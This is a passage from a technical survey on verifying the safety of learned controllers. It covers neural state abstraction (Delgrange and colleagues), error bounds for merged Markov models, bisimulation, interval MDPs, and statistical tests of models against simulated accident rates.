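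Abate describes a way to automate that choice. One program trains a neural network to satisfy the certificate's conditions at sample states. A solver for mathematical formulas then searches for any state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, the first program adds that state to its samples and retrains the network. The solver needs the full equations of the system. A statistical test can replace the solver and doesn't need these equations, but then the certificate is only probably valid.

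Samari and colleagues point out that a failed search doesn't show that the robot is unsafe, because a suitable function may exist that the search didn't find. Requiring the function's value never to rise also excludes many useful functions. One remedy is to allow small rises within every block of k steps, as long as the value is no higher at the end of the block than at the start, but such functions are harder to find.

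Certificates built from data alone have some of the same problems as the grid. Methods that rely on a Lipschitz constant between sample points need exponentially more samples as the number of coordinates grows. Other methods use knowledge of the system's structure. For instance, if the motion follows polynomial equations with unknown coefficients, one sufficiently varied recording can be enough. But Samari and colleagues report that the optimisation used for polynomial systems can rarely handle more than ten state variables.

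## Benchmark control tasks: letting a neural network learn the abstract states

A fixed grid has the same resolution everywhere, even where the detail makes no difference, and its number of cells multiplies with each added coordinate. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) instead uses a neural network to group states into cells. The method needs a simulator and a trained controller, but no equations of motion. It produces a simplified copy of the controller that works on the cells, a small MDP, and a formula that bounds how far the MDP's predictions can be from the original system's. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) kept this basic design and made the training faster and more reliable.

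### From a state to a string of bits

An *autoencoder* consists of an encoder network, which compresses its input into a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds an approximation of the input from the code. Here the input is a concrete state, such as the four variables of the cart-pole, and the code is a string of bits. All states with the same code form one cell, which the papers call a *latent state*. Nine bits give 2⁹ = 512 cells.

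The method copies the safety labels unchanged into reserved bits, so no cell can contain both safe and unsafe states. The cart-pole's code has three such bits, which record whether the cart is out of bounds, whether the pole leans too far and whether the episode has just ended. The other six bits divide the safe states into only 64 cells. A grid with that many cells would have fewer than three intervals for each of the four variables.

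The method trains three more parts alongside the encoder. The first gives the probability of each next code for a given code and action, and the second predicts the reward. The third is the simplified controller, which receives only the code and learns to imitate the original controller, a process called *distillation*. If the actions are continuous, like the force on a pendulum, the method also groups them into a few discrete actions. The training data come mainly from runs of the original controller.

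The 2021 version was hard to train because, without precautions, the encoder soon gave nearly every state one of the same few codes. The next code is then easy to predict, but a leaning pole and an upright one can share a code, so the simplified controller can't respond to them differently. Delgrange and colleagues avoided this by training in two phases and by replaying neglected or badly modelled transitions more often.

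The 2021 version also predicted each bit of the next code separately, which causes the same kind of error as the factored model's treatment of the gust. In an example from Delgrange and colleagues, a system moves either to a goal or to an unsafe state, but the model gives it a 25% chance of moving to a state that is both. In 2021 they worked around this by recounting the transitions between the learned cells over 200,000 simulated steps, much as Mosaic does on its grid. The 2023 version predicts each bit based on the earlier ones and needs no recount.

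### Two losses and a limit on the error

The formula uses two average errors. The *reward loss* L_R compares the model's rewards with the real ones, and the *transition loss* L_P compares the probabilities of the next cell:

L_R = E |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|,

L_P = E TV(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

Here φ(s) is the cell containing state s, and a is the action. R and R̄ are the real and modelled rewards, φP is the real distribution of the next cell, and P̄ is the model's. TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same group of cells. For example, if the real probabilities of "safe" and "crash" are 0.90 and 0.10 and the model's are 0.95 and 0.05, the distance is 0.05. E is the average over the states and actions that occur in the long run when the simplified controller steers the original system.

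The limit applies to a *discounted* probability of failure. A failure at step t counts as γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so late failures count for less. Let V(s) be the discounted probability of failure from s in the original system, and V̄(φ(s)) the model's figure for the cell that contains s. Then

E |V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γ · L_P / (1 − γ).

To sketch the proof, let D be the average error on the left. In one step, the model's wrong probabilities add at most L_P to the error on average. The error from the next state onwards is again D on average, because the next states follow the same long-run distribution. Both parts are weighted by γ, so D ≤ γ(L_P + D), and solving for D gives the formula. For total discounted reward, the bound is (L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ), where K bounds how much the model's values can differ from cell to cell.

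The choice of γ matters a great deal:

| γ | Weight of a failure at step 100 | Limit if L_P = 0.01 | Limit if L_P = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 39.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 9.99 | 400 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a limit of 1 or more is uninformative. A small γ gives a tight limit but puts almost no weight on failures that take a hundred steps to develop. When γ is large enough to count them, the limit is useful only if the transition loss is tiny.

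Suppose that, in the earlier example of two positions in one cell, the system restarts at a1 after every accident, so it spends a third of its time in each of a1, a2 and U. The counted model is off by 0.5 at a1 and a2 and correct at U, which makes the transition loss one third. The loss detects an error that Mosaic's comparison of labels would miss. But the limit on the model's average error is loose. At γ = 0.99 it is 33, while the actual average error is 0.003. Nearly every run soon ends at U, both in the model and in reality, so confusing the two positions makes little difference to the discounted probability.

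### Measuring the losses on a single run

Measuring the total variation distance directly would require restarting the simulator many times from exactly the same state. Delgrange and colleagues found a substitute that needs only ordinary runs. At each step, the program takes the probability the model gave to the cell that came next and subtracts it from 1. The average estimates an upper bound on L_P, which can safely replace L_P in the formula.

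By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimates of both losses are within ε of their true averages, with probability at least 1 − δ, after ln(4/δ) / (2ε²) steps. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps. A simulator can run that many quickly, but at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 in the transition loss adds 0.99 to the limit, making it almost useless even if the measured loss is zero. Getting the limit itself to within 0.01 would take about 330 million steps. These step counts assume independent samples, but successive states of one run are far from independent.

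Another drawback of the substitute is that it counts randomness as error. Suppose a system moves to either of two cells with equal probability and the model has this exactly right. The transition loss is zero, but the substitute is 0.5, because the model assigned only a 50% probability to the cell the system moved to. This happens even with deterministic physics, because the system's position within a cell is unknown and the model has to treat the next cell as random. For the limit to fall below 1 at γ = 0.99, the model would have to predict the next cell with about 99% probability on average.

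### Results on five tasks

Both papers use the same five tasks: the cart-pole, the pendulum, the mountain car, a two-jointed arm (the "acrobot") that must swing its tip above a line, and a spacecraft that must land softly. The table shows the models that Delgrange and colleagues selected for verification in 2023. They used γ = 0.99, and the limit in the second-to-last column is 99 times the transition loss.

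| Task | State variables | Cells | Training steps | Reward loss | Transition loss | Limit on the error | Discounted failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 512 | 120,000 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1,024 | 232,000 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 430,000 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 16,384 | 320,000 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
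| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 370,000 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

None of the five limits gives any information about the failure probability. The 2021 paper describes its transition losses, which were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, as upper limits on the difference in value. Under the paper's formula for failure probabilities, this is guaranteed only if γ is at most 0.5.

The models may be much better than the limits suggest. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the total discounted reward in each model with the average from running the simplified controller in the original system. The differences ranged from 0.04 for the lunar lander to 4.3 for the pendulum. If the rewards lie between −½ and ½, as the theory requires, two totals could differ by as much as 100, so these differences are fairly small. But the paper doesn't compare the failure probabilities in the last column with simulated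 failure rates.

Discounting also makes those probabilities hard to interpret. The cart-pole's 0.032 would mean failure in 3.2% of runs if every failure came immediately, but in 24% of runs if they all came at step 200. For the acrobot, failure means the episode ends before the arm reaches its goal. Acrobot episodes normally end after 500 steps, and 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is 0.007. If the experiment kept that limit, a controller that failed every time would have a discounted failure probability of only 0.007 in the original system, so the model's 0.002 is weak evidence that the controller rarely fails.

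On all five tasks, the simplified controllers came close to the original controllers' average reward, and sometimes exceeded it. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that giving similar states the same action removes some of the originals' erratic decisions. The 2023 method reached this performance up to ten times faster than the 2021 method, which sometimes needed all of its allotted training. Controllers that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, were laborious to copy with the 2023 method.

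### The guarantee covers the copy

Even a tight limit would apply only to the simplified controller, so an engineer would have to install that controller and the encoder in place of the original network to benefit from it. Delgrange and colleagues point out that measuring the losses on the original network's runs isn't enough, because the simplified controller may make different choices and reach different states. The Bacci–Parker method covers the original network, but it requires known physics.

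The copy can also get into situations that the original always avoided, so the training data contain no examples of them. The 2021 paper suggests either training the original from random starting states, so that it copes with more situations, or letting the copy make some of the decisions while the program collects data. In some experiments, the copy made half of the decisions at first, and its share gradually fell to zero.

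The limit is also an average over the states that the copy visits. If one step in 10,000 takes place in a dangerous region where the model is completely wrong, this adds at most 0.0001 to the transition loss, which the engineer would hardly notice. The papers also include a limit for pairs of individual states in the same cell, but it multiplies the average limit by the sum of 1/ξ(s) for the two states, where ξ(s) is the share of time spent in s. For two states that each take up one step in 10,000, the factor is 20,000. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, point out that a limit of this form is undefined in continuous spaces, where the probability of being in any exact state is normally zero.

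### Changing the controller

*Deep SPI* extends the average limit to a controller that differs slightly from the one that collected the data. If no action becomes more than D times as likely as before, the denominator 1 − γ becomes 1/D − γ. At γ = 0.99, allowing actions to become 0.5% more likely roughly doubles the limit, and at about 1% the formula no longer gives a limit. This version applies to the total reward from the starting state and multiplies the limit by the average episode length.

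A maze in the same paper shows why a changed controller can invalidate learned cells. The agent usually enters an upper corridor and occasionally a lower one. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns the same small reward, but moving up earns a large reward in the upper corridor and a heavy penalty in the lower one. An agent that always moves right has no reason to distinguish the two ends. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, gave both ends the same code, kept moving right and earned about 4.8. The new algorithm distinguished them and earned about 8. In a safety model, cells learned from one controller may therefore hide a danger that only the next version encounters.

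Delgrange and colleagues also tested the new algorithm on 57 Atari games, where it outperformed PPO overall. In practice, the algorithm discourages large changes to the controller but doesn't forbid them, so the condition in the theorem might not hold. The codes in these experiments are also continuous, so a model checker such as PRISM couldn't list the states.

An engineer can also train a cell-based controller from the start instead of copying an existing one. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) does this for separate rooms of a larger map. Each room's model gives the chance of leaving safely by a particular exit, and a planner uses these chances to choose a route. In a grid world with moving obstacles, a standard learning algorithm didn't find a way to a distant target, but the combined controller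 reached it with high probability. The observed success rates were close to the predicted ones. This comparison is more relevant to safety than the 2023 comparison of rewards because it tests the probability of reaching a goal without an accident.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) groups whole histories instead of single states and predicts several steps at a time. It proves that histories with the same code have the same future in terms of rewards and later codes, provided that training reaches the optimum of its objective and the networks are flexible enough. An engineer usually can't tell whether training has reached that optimum. The limit from the two losses is weak in practice, but it applies to whatever model the training produced.

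### Automata learning from recorded runs

*Automata learning* also builds an MDP from recorded runs, but it finds the states by comparing what happens after different histories. A common version arranges the runs in a tree and merges two branches if what follows them is statistically similar enough. In the example with two positions in one cell, every run reads "A, A, U". The first A always leads to another A and the second always leads to U, so the algorithm keeps them apart even though they look identical when observed. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler and colleagues applied automata learning to four of the five tasks above and computed controllers from the learned MDPs. Their lunar-lander controller earned at least as much reward as deep reinforcement learning. This shows that the model is good enough for choosing actions, but it doesn't test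 the model's accident probabilities. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) combines this kind of learning with a shield. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites two of the tests that Tappler and others have developed for trained agents, one based on search and one that concentrates on the agent's most important decisions.

Recent work applies the same idea to systems whose present observation doesn't determine what happens next. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm by Abadi and Brafman that groups histories by how often each next state followed them, then learns a small machine that assigns each new history to a group. The main difficulty is scale. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents a faster method. On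 a 3-by-3 grid, this method found the right machine in 1.3 seconds, while the two methods it was compared with took 5.3 and 104 seconds. On a 5-by-5 grid, it took 56 seconds, and both others ran out of time.

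## What the models leave out, and how errors grow over time

All the methods so far leave something out to make the system small enough to analyse. They differ in which part they simplify, where their probabilities come from and what must be true for their results to hold.

| Case | Simplified part | Source of the probabilities | Meaning of a choice | Assumption behind the result | Kind of answer |
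|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, fuel and reactor control, Xie and colleagues | The whole loop | Counts from 20,000 random runs | A rounded controller output | States in a cell behave alike, and the runs resemble real use | Estimate |
| Taxiing, Păsăreanu and colleagues | Camera, vision network and motion | Error table from 11,108 images | No choices | The images are representative, and misreadings are independent | Estimate, with confidence intervals for very short runs |
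| Emergency braking, Cleaveland and colleagues | Object detector and motion | Detection counts, turned into widened intervals | A position and speed within the cell | The fitted curve changes at least as much as the true detection rate | Bound with stated confidence |
| Cart-pole and pendulum, Bacci and Parker | States, enclosed in boxes | Given fault rates | A part of the box | The equations and fault rates are right | Bound that holds outright |
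| Collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues | States, grouped in cells | Assumed pilot behaviour | An advisory possible in the cell | Pilots behave as assumed | Bound that holds outright |
| Robots with unknown dynamics, Nazeri and colleagues | States and motion | Recorded transitions, turned into intervals | A command to the robot | The Lipschitz constant is high enough, and the samples are independent | Bound with stated confidence |
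| Learned cells, Delgrange and colleagues | States and controller | A network trained on simulated runs | An action of the simplified controller | The measured losses reflect long-run behaviour | Estimate, with a limit on its average error |

A bound that "holds outright" has no sampling error, but it still depends on the assumption in the same row. If real pilots respond more slowly than Katz and colleagues assumed, the true risk could exceed their bound.

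### Forgetting how the system got there

A car approaches a stopped vehicle 30 metres ahead at a steady 5 metres per second. The model divides this distance into three 10-metre cells and uses a time step of 0.1 seconds. The car takes 20 steps to cross a cell, so it stays in the cell for 19 of every 20 recorded steps and leaves on the other. A model built by counting these transitions therefore gives the car a 5% chance of leaving the cell at every step, however long it has been there.

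The real car takes exactly 60 steps to reach the vehicle, so a collision is impossible within 30 steps and certain within 60. The model gives a collision probability of 19% within 30 steps and 58% within 60. Whether the model overestimates or underestimates the risk depends on the horizon, as in the earlier example of two positions in one cell.

In both examples, the cell doesn't record when the system entered it, so the sequence of cells is no longer a Markov chain, even though the full physical state is enough to predict the next cell. The next transition can also depend on the previous action. In an example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), one action leads to state 2a and another to state 2b. After 2a and 2b are merged, taking the first of these actions from the merged state leads to state 3 with probability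 1 or 0, depending on which action came before.

Merging is harmless if every state in a cell has the same probability of moving to each of the other cells. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) attributes this *lumpability condition* to Kemeny and Snell (1960) and treats it as a modelling choice, because an analyst can define the cells so that it holds. Half-metre cells would meet the condition for the approaching car, which crosses exactly one per step, but not for a car travelling at 4 metres per second, and a model of real traffic has to cover a continuous range of speeds.

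The condition is stricter than a risk calculation needs. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that an MDP can give the right values even if the merged process isn't Markov, roughly as long as all states in a cell have the same value. If one state in a cell always moves to cell B and another always moves to cell C, the merged process has lost information. But if the remaining risk is 1% from both B and C, the model gives the right risk however it divides the probability between them.

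However, the analyst has to know each state's remaining risk before grouping states by it. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, accept this circularity for now. Their method first solves a finite MDP completely, then looks for the variable values that make a state safe or dangerous, and merges states that share them. For example, if an electric taxi must not run out of battery, whether it has a passenger does not affect that risk, so states that differ only in the passenger can share a cell.

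The simplest version kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. Schmidt and colleagues also applied the groupings they found on small models to larger versions of the same systems, which would avoid solving the large models first. The large models still shrank to less than 20% of their size, but the decisions computed from the reduced models were often worse, and in some cases were the worst possible.

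### Probabilities that change with the controller

Merging states means averaging their transition probabilities:

P(A, a, B) = Σ w(s) · P(s, a, B),

where the sum runs over the states s in cell A, and the weights w(s) add up to one. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines merged models in this way, and so do Vereecken and colleagues, who point out that every choice of weights produces a different valid MDP. In Mosaic, the weights are the shares of the recorded steps that started in each part of the cell.

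Those shares depend on the controller. For example, a cell may contain cars that are closing in, which have a 10% chance of entering an unsafe cell at the next step, and cars that are falling back, which have none. If the car is closing in during 20% of its visits to the cell, the model records a 2% risk per step. With the same car and cells, a retrained network that brakes later might raise that share to 60% and the risk to 6%. An engineer who kept the old model would then underestimate the risk by a factor of three.

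The weights can also change during a single run. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the merged dynamics may depend on the time step as well as the controller. If every run starts with the car closing in, a weight averaged over whole runs understates the danger in the first few seconds.

*The implications of state aggregation in deteriorating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) weights states by the share of time the system spends in each in the long run. The paper accepts the loss of the Markov property because a small model can still be the most useful one for a given application, for instance because people can interpret it. This approach is reasonable for choosing between actions but less convincing for estimating the probability of an accident within ten steps, because the system may still be far from its long-run pattern by then.

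### Between one step and the next

A model with discrete steps represents the system only at certain moments, so a violation that begins and ends between two of them doesn't appear in the model. For example, suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres behind another. At one sample the gap is 10.5 metres and shrinking by 3 metres per second, and the car is braking 6 metres per second squared harder than the one in front. One second later the gap is 10.5 metres again. Both samples satisfy the requirement, but halfway between them the gap was 9.75 metres.

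Adding a margin to the required gap allows for dips between samples. If the gap's acceleration never exceeds a in either direction and the samples are Δ seconds apart, the gap can't fall more than aΔ²/8 below the lower of two consecutive samples. In the example this is 6 × 1²/8 = 0.75 metres, exactly the amount by which the gap dipped. An engineer who requires at least 10.75 metres at every sample can be sure of at least 10 metres in between. With samples every tenth of a second, a margin of less than a centimetre is enough.

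Short steps, however, make the system spend more steps in each cell, which caused the problem with the approaching car. With a step of 2 seconds, that car would cross exactly one cell per step, and the counted model would predict the collision perfectly. But with the same limit on acceleration, the margin would have to be 3 metres. Shrinking the cells along with the steps avoids this conflict but makes the model larger.

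### Accidents that no run contains

A model whose probabilities are counted from data can predict accidents that never happened in that data. Suppose an accident requires three faults in the same run, and each fault occurs in 1% of runs. If the faults are independent, all three occur together in one run in a million. A set of 20,000 runs would almost certainly contain no such accident, but it would contain about 200 examples of each fault. The model can combine the frequencies of the three faults to get the right figure.

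This is a major advantage over counting accidents directly, but it relies on the property that merging tends to destroy. Suppose a patch of ice also causes all three faults at once in one run out of 100,000, and no variable in the model records ice. The frequency of each fault hardly changes, and there is still an 80% chance that 20,000 runs contain no accident. The true risk is now 11 in a million, but the model's estimate is still about 1 in a million.

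A conservative model such as Bacci and Parker's misses the ice too, unless the analyst has included it among the faults.

### From an error per step to an error per run

Suppose a model's probabilities are slightly wrong at every step. The error in an accident probability then has a simple limit. Let e be the largest total variation distance (the measure used in the transition loss) between the real distribution of the next cell and the model's, over all concrete states. The limit follows from running the real system and the model side by side:

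1. Both start in the same cell.
2. As long as they are in the same cell, one random draw can decide the next move of both so that they stay together with probability at least 1 − e. For example, if the real chance of a crash is 0.10 and the model's is 0.05, draw a number between 0 and 1. The real system crashes if the number is below 0.10, and the model if it is below 0.05. They separate only if it lies in between.
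3. After h steps, they have stayed together throughout with probability at least (1 − e)ʰ.
4. If they have stayed together, an accident has happened either in both or in neither.

The two accident probabilities therefore differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)ʰ ≤ h · e.

With e = 0.01 and h = 50, the first expression is 0.39 and the second is 0.5. The table gives the first expression for other values.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
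|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.049 |

An engineer who wants to certify a risk below 1% over 50 steps needs an error per step well below 0.0002, because at 0.0002 the limit on the accumulated error is already 1%.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this limit for systems with continuous states using *approximate bisimulation*, which relates states whose next steps have nearly the same probabilities. The limit covers every event that depends only on the labels seen during the h steps. No smaller formula holds in general, because if one system never fails and another fails with probability e at each step, their risks of failing within h steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − e)ʰ. A related definition in *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations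 for PCTL* (2021) also leads to an error that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Bian and Abate's test case is a weather model in which rain and humidity affect each other. They divided humidity into 1,000 intervals, which kept e below 0.001, and calculated a probability of 0.3654 for two rainy days in a row within the next three days, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact value is 0.3658, so the actual error was about a seventh of the limit.

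Such a gap is common because the limit assumes the largest possible error at every step, always in the same direction. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) gives another reason: runs that have already reached the event in question can't add further error.

Without a further condition, the error over an unlimited horizon has no useful limit. A system that fails with probability 0.0001 per step will eventually fail, while a system that differs from it by only 0.0001 per step may never fail. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives one such condition. If a label marks all states from which failure is impossible, such as a car being parked, the error is at most e times the expected number of steps until the system fails or reaches one of those states. For trips that last 200 steps on average,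 an e of 0.0001 gives a limit of 0.02. The discounted limit from Delgrange and colleagues has the same structure, because a discount factor of 0.99 works like a 1% chance that the run ends at each step.

### Why a single e rarely exists

The derivation needs a single e that is valid for every state in every cell. In the approaching-car model, the true chance of leaving a cell is 0 at the first 19 of the 20 positions and 1 at the last, while the model always gives 0.05. The error is 0.05 at the first 19 positions and 0.95 at the last, so e is 0.95 and the limit is almost 1 after two steps.

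Any system with deterministic motion has this problem wherever some states in a cell cross a border and others don't. Random disturbances help because they make the probability of crossing a border change gradually with the starting point. Suppose a car's next position varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Moving its starting point by a small distance d then changes the distribution of the next position by about 0.4 × d / 10 cm. To keep e at 0.01, the cells could be no wider than 2.5 millimetres, so covering 20 metres would take 8,000 cells in one coordinate alone. Bian and Abate's general method for choosing cells also requires the probabilities of the next state to vary smoothly with the current state.

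A small average error is easier to achieve than a small worst-case error. The induction behind the backward computation shows that the error over h steps is at most the sum of the per-step errors along the real system's path, averaged over runs. This is the finite-horizon counterpart of the limit that Delgrange and colleagues use. For the approaching car, the average error per step is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which adds up to 5.7 over 60 steps. This bound is also too loose to be useful, since the actual error is 0.42.

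How states are grouped can also invalidate the calculation. An analyst might merge neighbouring states whenever their probabilities of moving to an unsafe cell differ by no more than one percentage point. A row of 101 states with probabilities of 0%, 1%, 2%, up to 100% would then form a single cell. Bian and Abate show that a definition of similarity used in some earlier work allows such chains, and that two "similar" states can then have risks of 0 and 1 after only two steps, however small the permitted difference is. Their own condition compares every pair of states in a cell. Spork and colleagues prove that the definitions best suited to merging are hard to check, because deciding whether two states are similar in this sense is NP-complete.

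Interval MDPs don't need a single e for the whole model. Nazeri and colleagues argue that bounds that accumulate error over time become too conservative for long runs, so they put the uncertainty into the individual transitions instead. This helps most when the uncertainty is uneven. Suppose a model is exact except in one cell, where its probabilities could be off by 0.2, and the system spends exactly one step of each run in that cell. With e = 0.2, the error bound over 50 steps is practically 1. An interval MDP applies the uncertainty only in that cell, so the computed risk can shift by at most 0.2 in either direction.

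### A close estimate or a safe bound

Schmidt and colleagues build several models from the same cells to compare estimates with bounds. The first averages the probabilities in each cell, as a counted model does. The second replaces them with intervals that cover every state in the cell. The third is a game in which an opponent picks the state within each cell, much as a scheduler picks a part of the box in the Bacci–Parker method.

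They prove that the interval model and the game always give a range that contains the true value, whereas the averaged model can be wrong in either direction. In their example, the highest probability of reaching a certain state is 0.6. Averaging gives 0.5 if two particular states share a cell, and 1 if a third state is added to that cell. If the state being reached is an accident, 0.5 understates the danger, and nothing in the averaged model shows whether its estimate is too high or too low.

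An engineer can't correct for this by adding a fixed safety margin, because the error can change sign. For the approaching car, the estimate is 19 points too high at 30 steps and 42 points too low at 60. A conservative model's estimate may be far from the truth, but its error always has the same sign as long as the model's assumptions hold.

The argument for estimates is that a correct bound can be too loose to certify a safe system. For the bouncing ball, the bound was 0.63 and the true risk was zero. Suppose a car may go on sale only if its risk per trip is at most 1%, and a counted model gives an estimate of 0.4% while a conservative model gives an upper bound of 6%. If the true risk is 0.5%, the estimate leads to the right decision and the bound keeps a safe car off the road. But the estimate would also allow the car to be sold if the true risk were 3%, which is over the limit. The two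 figures alone don't show whether the true risk is within the limit.

Bounds are also a poor way to compare designs. A change to the controller could lower the bound from 6% to 4% while raising the true risk from 0.5% to 2%, because the bounds guarantee only that the risk was below 6% before and is below 4% now. Comparing two estimates made with the same cells may work better if their errors are similar, though a new controller also changes the weights within each cell.

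Bounds can also be tight. In the experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, the game often determined the true value exactly, with a range of zero width. With their most detailed grouping, the ranges were small on 10 of 14 benchmarks. The averaged models also often led to nearly optimal decisions, but sometimes to very bad ones. The benchmarks were finite models with known probabilities, so the ranges didn't have to cover sampling error or continuous motion. A car or an aircraft adds both, so the range has to be wider.

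## Testing a model against the system it stands for

An engineer can only find out how wrong a model is by comparing it with the system. The easiest comparisons check labels or single steps, and the hardest need accidents, physical hardware or long periods of operation. All of them need runs that the engineer didn't use to build the model. The engineer has to set aside whole runs rather than individual steps, because neighbouring steps of one run are nearly identical.

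### Checking the labels

The simplest test compares the safety label of each fresh state with the label of its cell, as Xie and colleagues did for Mosaic. Like Mosaic's score, the result means little unless it is compared with the score from giving every state the same label. Suppose 100,000 fresh states include 1,000 unsafe ones. The model correctly labels 900 of these unsafe, but also labels 4,000 safe states unsafe. Its labels are correct for 95.9% of the states, whereas labelling every state safe would be correct for 99%. However, labelling every state safe would miss all the unsafe ones, while the model identifies 90% of them, with 18% of its unsafe labels correct.

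The number of separate runs matters too. If the 1,000 unsafe states come from ten runs, the 100 that the model missed could make up one entire accident out of the ten.

Since the test ignores how the system moves between cells, a model can pass it with every transition probability wrong.

### Predicting the next cell

The next test compares the model's transition probabilities with the frequencies in fresh runs. For example, the earlier cell had probabilities of 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01, where the last is the chance of moving to an unsafe cell. In 1,000 fresh steps from this cell, the engineer expects about 10 to end in the unsafe cell but counts 20. If 0.01 were correct, a count of 20 or more would occur in about 1 in 300 such tests, so the true figure is probably higher.

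The problem may be too little data rather than the cells. The 0.01 came from 2 steps out of 200, and a true probability of 0.02 would produce 2 or fewer about a quarter of the time. An engineer who makes 1,000 such comparisons should also expect about three results this extreme even from a perfect model, and so needs a stricter threshold.

*Likelihood* combines all these comparisons into one score. For each fresh step, the engineer takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the cell that came next, then averages the results. The best possible score is zero. If the model assigned zero probability to even one of these steps, the score is minus infinity, so the test exposes missing transitions.

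Scores are only comparable between models with the same cells, because a model that merges all states into one cell always predicts the next cell correctly and so gets the best possible score, zero.

Likelihood also gives little weight to rare dangers. Suppose the true probabilities of two safe cells and an unsafe one are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A model that gives 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 has the correct probability for the unsafe cell, but its average log-likelihood per step is 0.021 below that of the true probabilities. A second model gives the unsafe cell 0.001, a tenth of the true figure, and scales up the other two in proportion. Its average is only 0.014 below, so it ranks above the first model. An engineer who chooses models for safety should therefore check the transitions into unsafe cells separately.

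Both versions of this test miss the error in the example of two positions in one cell, because half of the steps from A lead to U in fresh runs, as the model predicts.

### Looking for memory

The engineer finds that error by grouping the steps by what happened before them. In the two-position example, separating a run's first step in A from its second splits the pooled probability of one-half into 0 and 1. In a true Markov chain, the groups would differ in their transition frequencies only by chance.

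Grouping by the number of steps since the car entered a cell can show a model's error more clearly than grouping by the previous cell. The approaching car from the last section takes 20 steps to cross a cell, and the model gives it a 5% chance of leaving at each step. With grouping by the previous cell, a car that has just entered never leaves on the next step, while 1 in 19 (5.3%) of the cars already in the cell one step earlier leaves. About 60 entries without an immediate exit are enough to show that something is wrong, but the difference between 0% and 5.3% looks harmless. Grouping by steps since entry gives a 0% chance of leaving for each of the first 19 steps and 100% for the twentieth.

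The same test works for a camera. The engineer computes the detector's miss rate separately for images that follow a miss and images that follow a detection. In the earlier example of clustered misses, the overall miss rate of 10% would split into 90% after a miss and about 1% after a detection.

Each extra piece of history splits the data into smaller groups. If a cell has ten possible predecessors, each group contains a tenth of the steps on average. The test also misses differences that don't show up in the recorded history. If half of the cars entering a cell are on ice and half are on dry road, but both halves came from the same neighbouring cells, grouping by the previous cell won't reveal the difference.

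### Counting accidents

The most direct test compares the model's accident probability with the share of simulated runs that end in an accident. It checks labels, transition probabilities and memory together, because all of them affect the result. Cleaveland and colleagues made this comparison using 500 braking runs in CARLA.

By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the accident rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes

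n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, that is 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400. At 36 seconds per run, the average for Mosaic's simulations, one processor would need nearly eight days. As with the braking detector, Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic for rare events. If the true rate is near 1%, a few hundred runs usually give an error below 0.01, but an error of 0.01 is then as large as the rate itself.

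When no accident occurs in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, as it was for test drives:

| Runs without an accident | 95% upper limit on the accident rate | Time on one processor at 36 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 12.5 days |
| 3 million | one in a million | 3.4 years |

A thousand processors would finish the runs in the last row in just over a day. But if one accident occurs in those runs, the engineer needs about 4.7 million runs to support the same limit.

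Peper and colleagues compared their interval MDP for the waypoint task with 1,000 simulated runs in each of several environments. Under normal conditions, every run succeeded, which gives a 99% confidence interval of 0.9947 to 1 for the success rate. The model's range was 0.58 to 1, which includes the observed rate. It would also include the rate of a system that failed four times in ten, so this is a weak test of the model.

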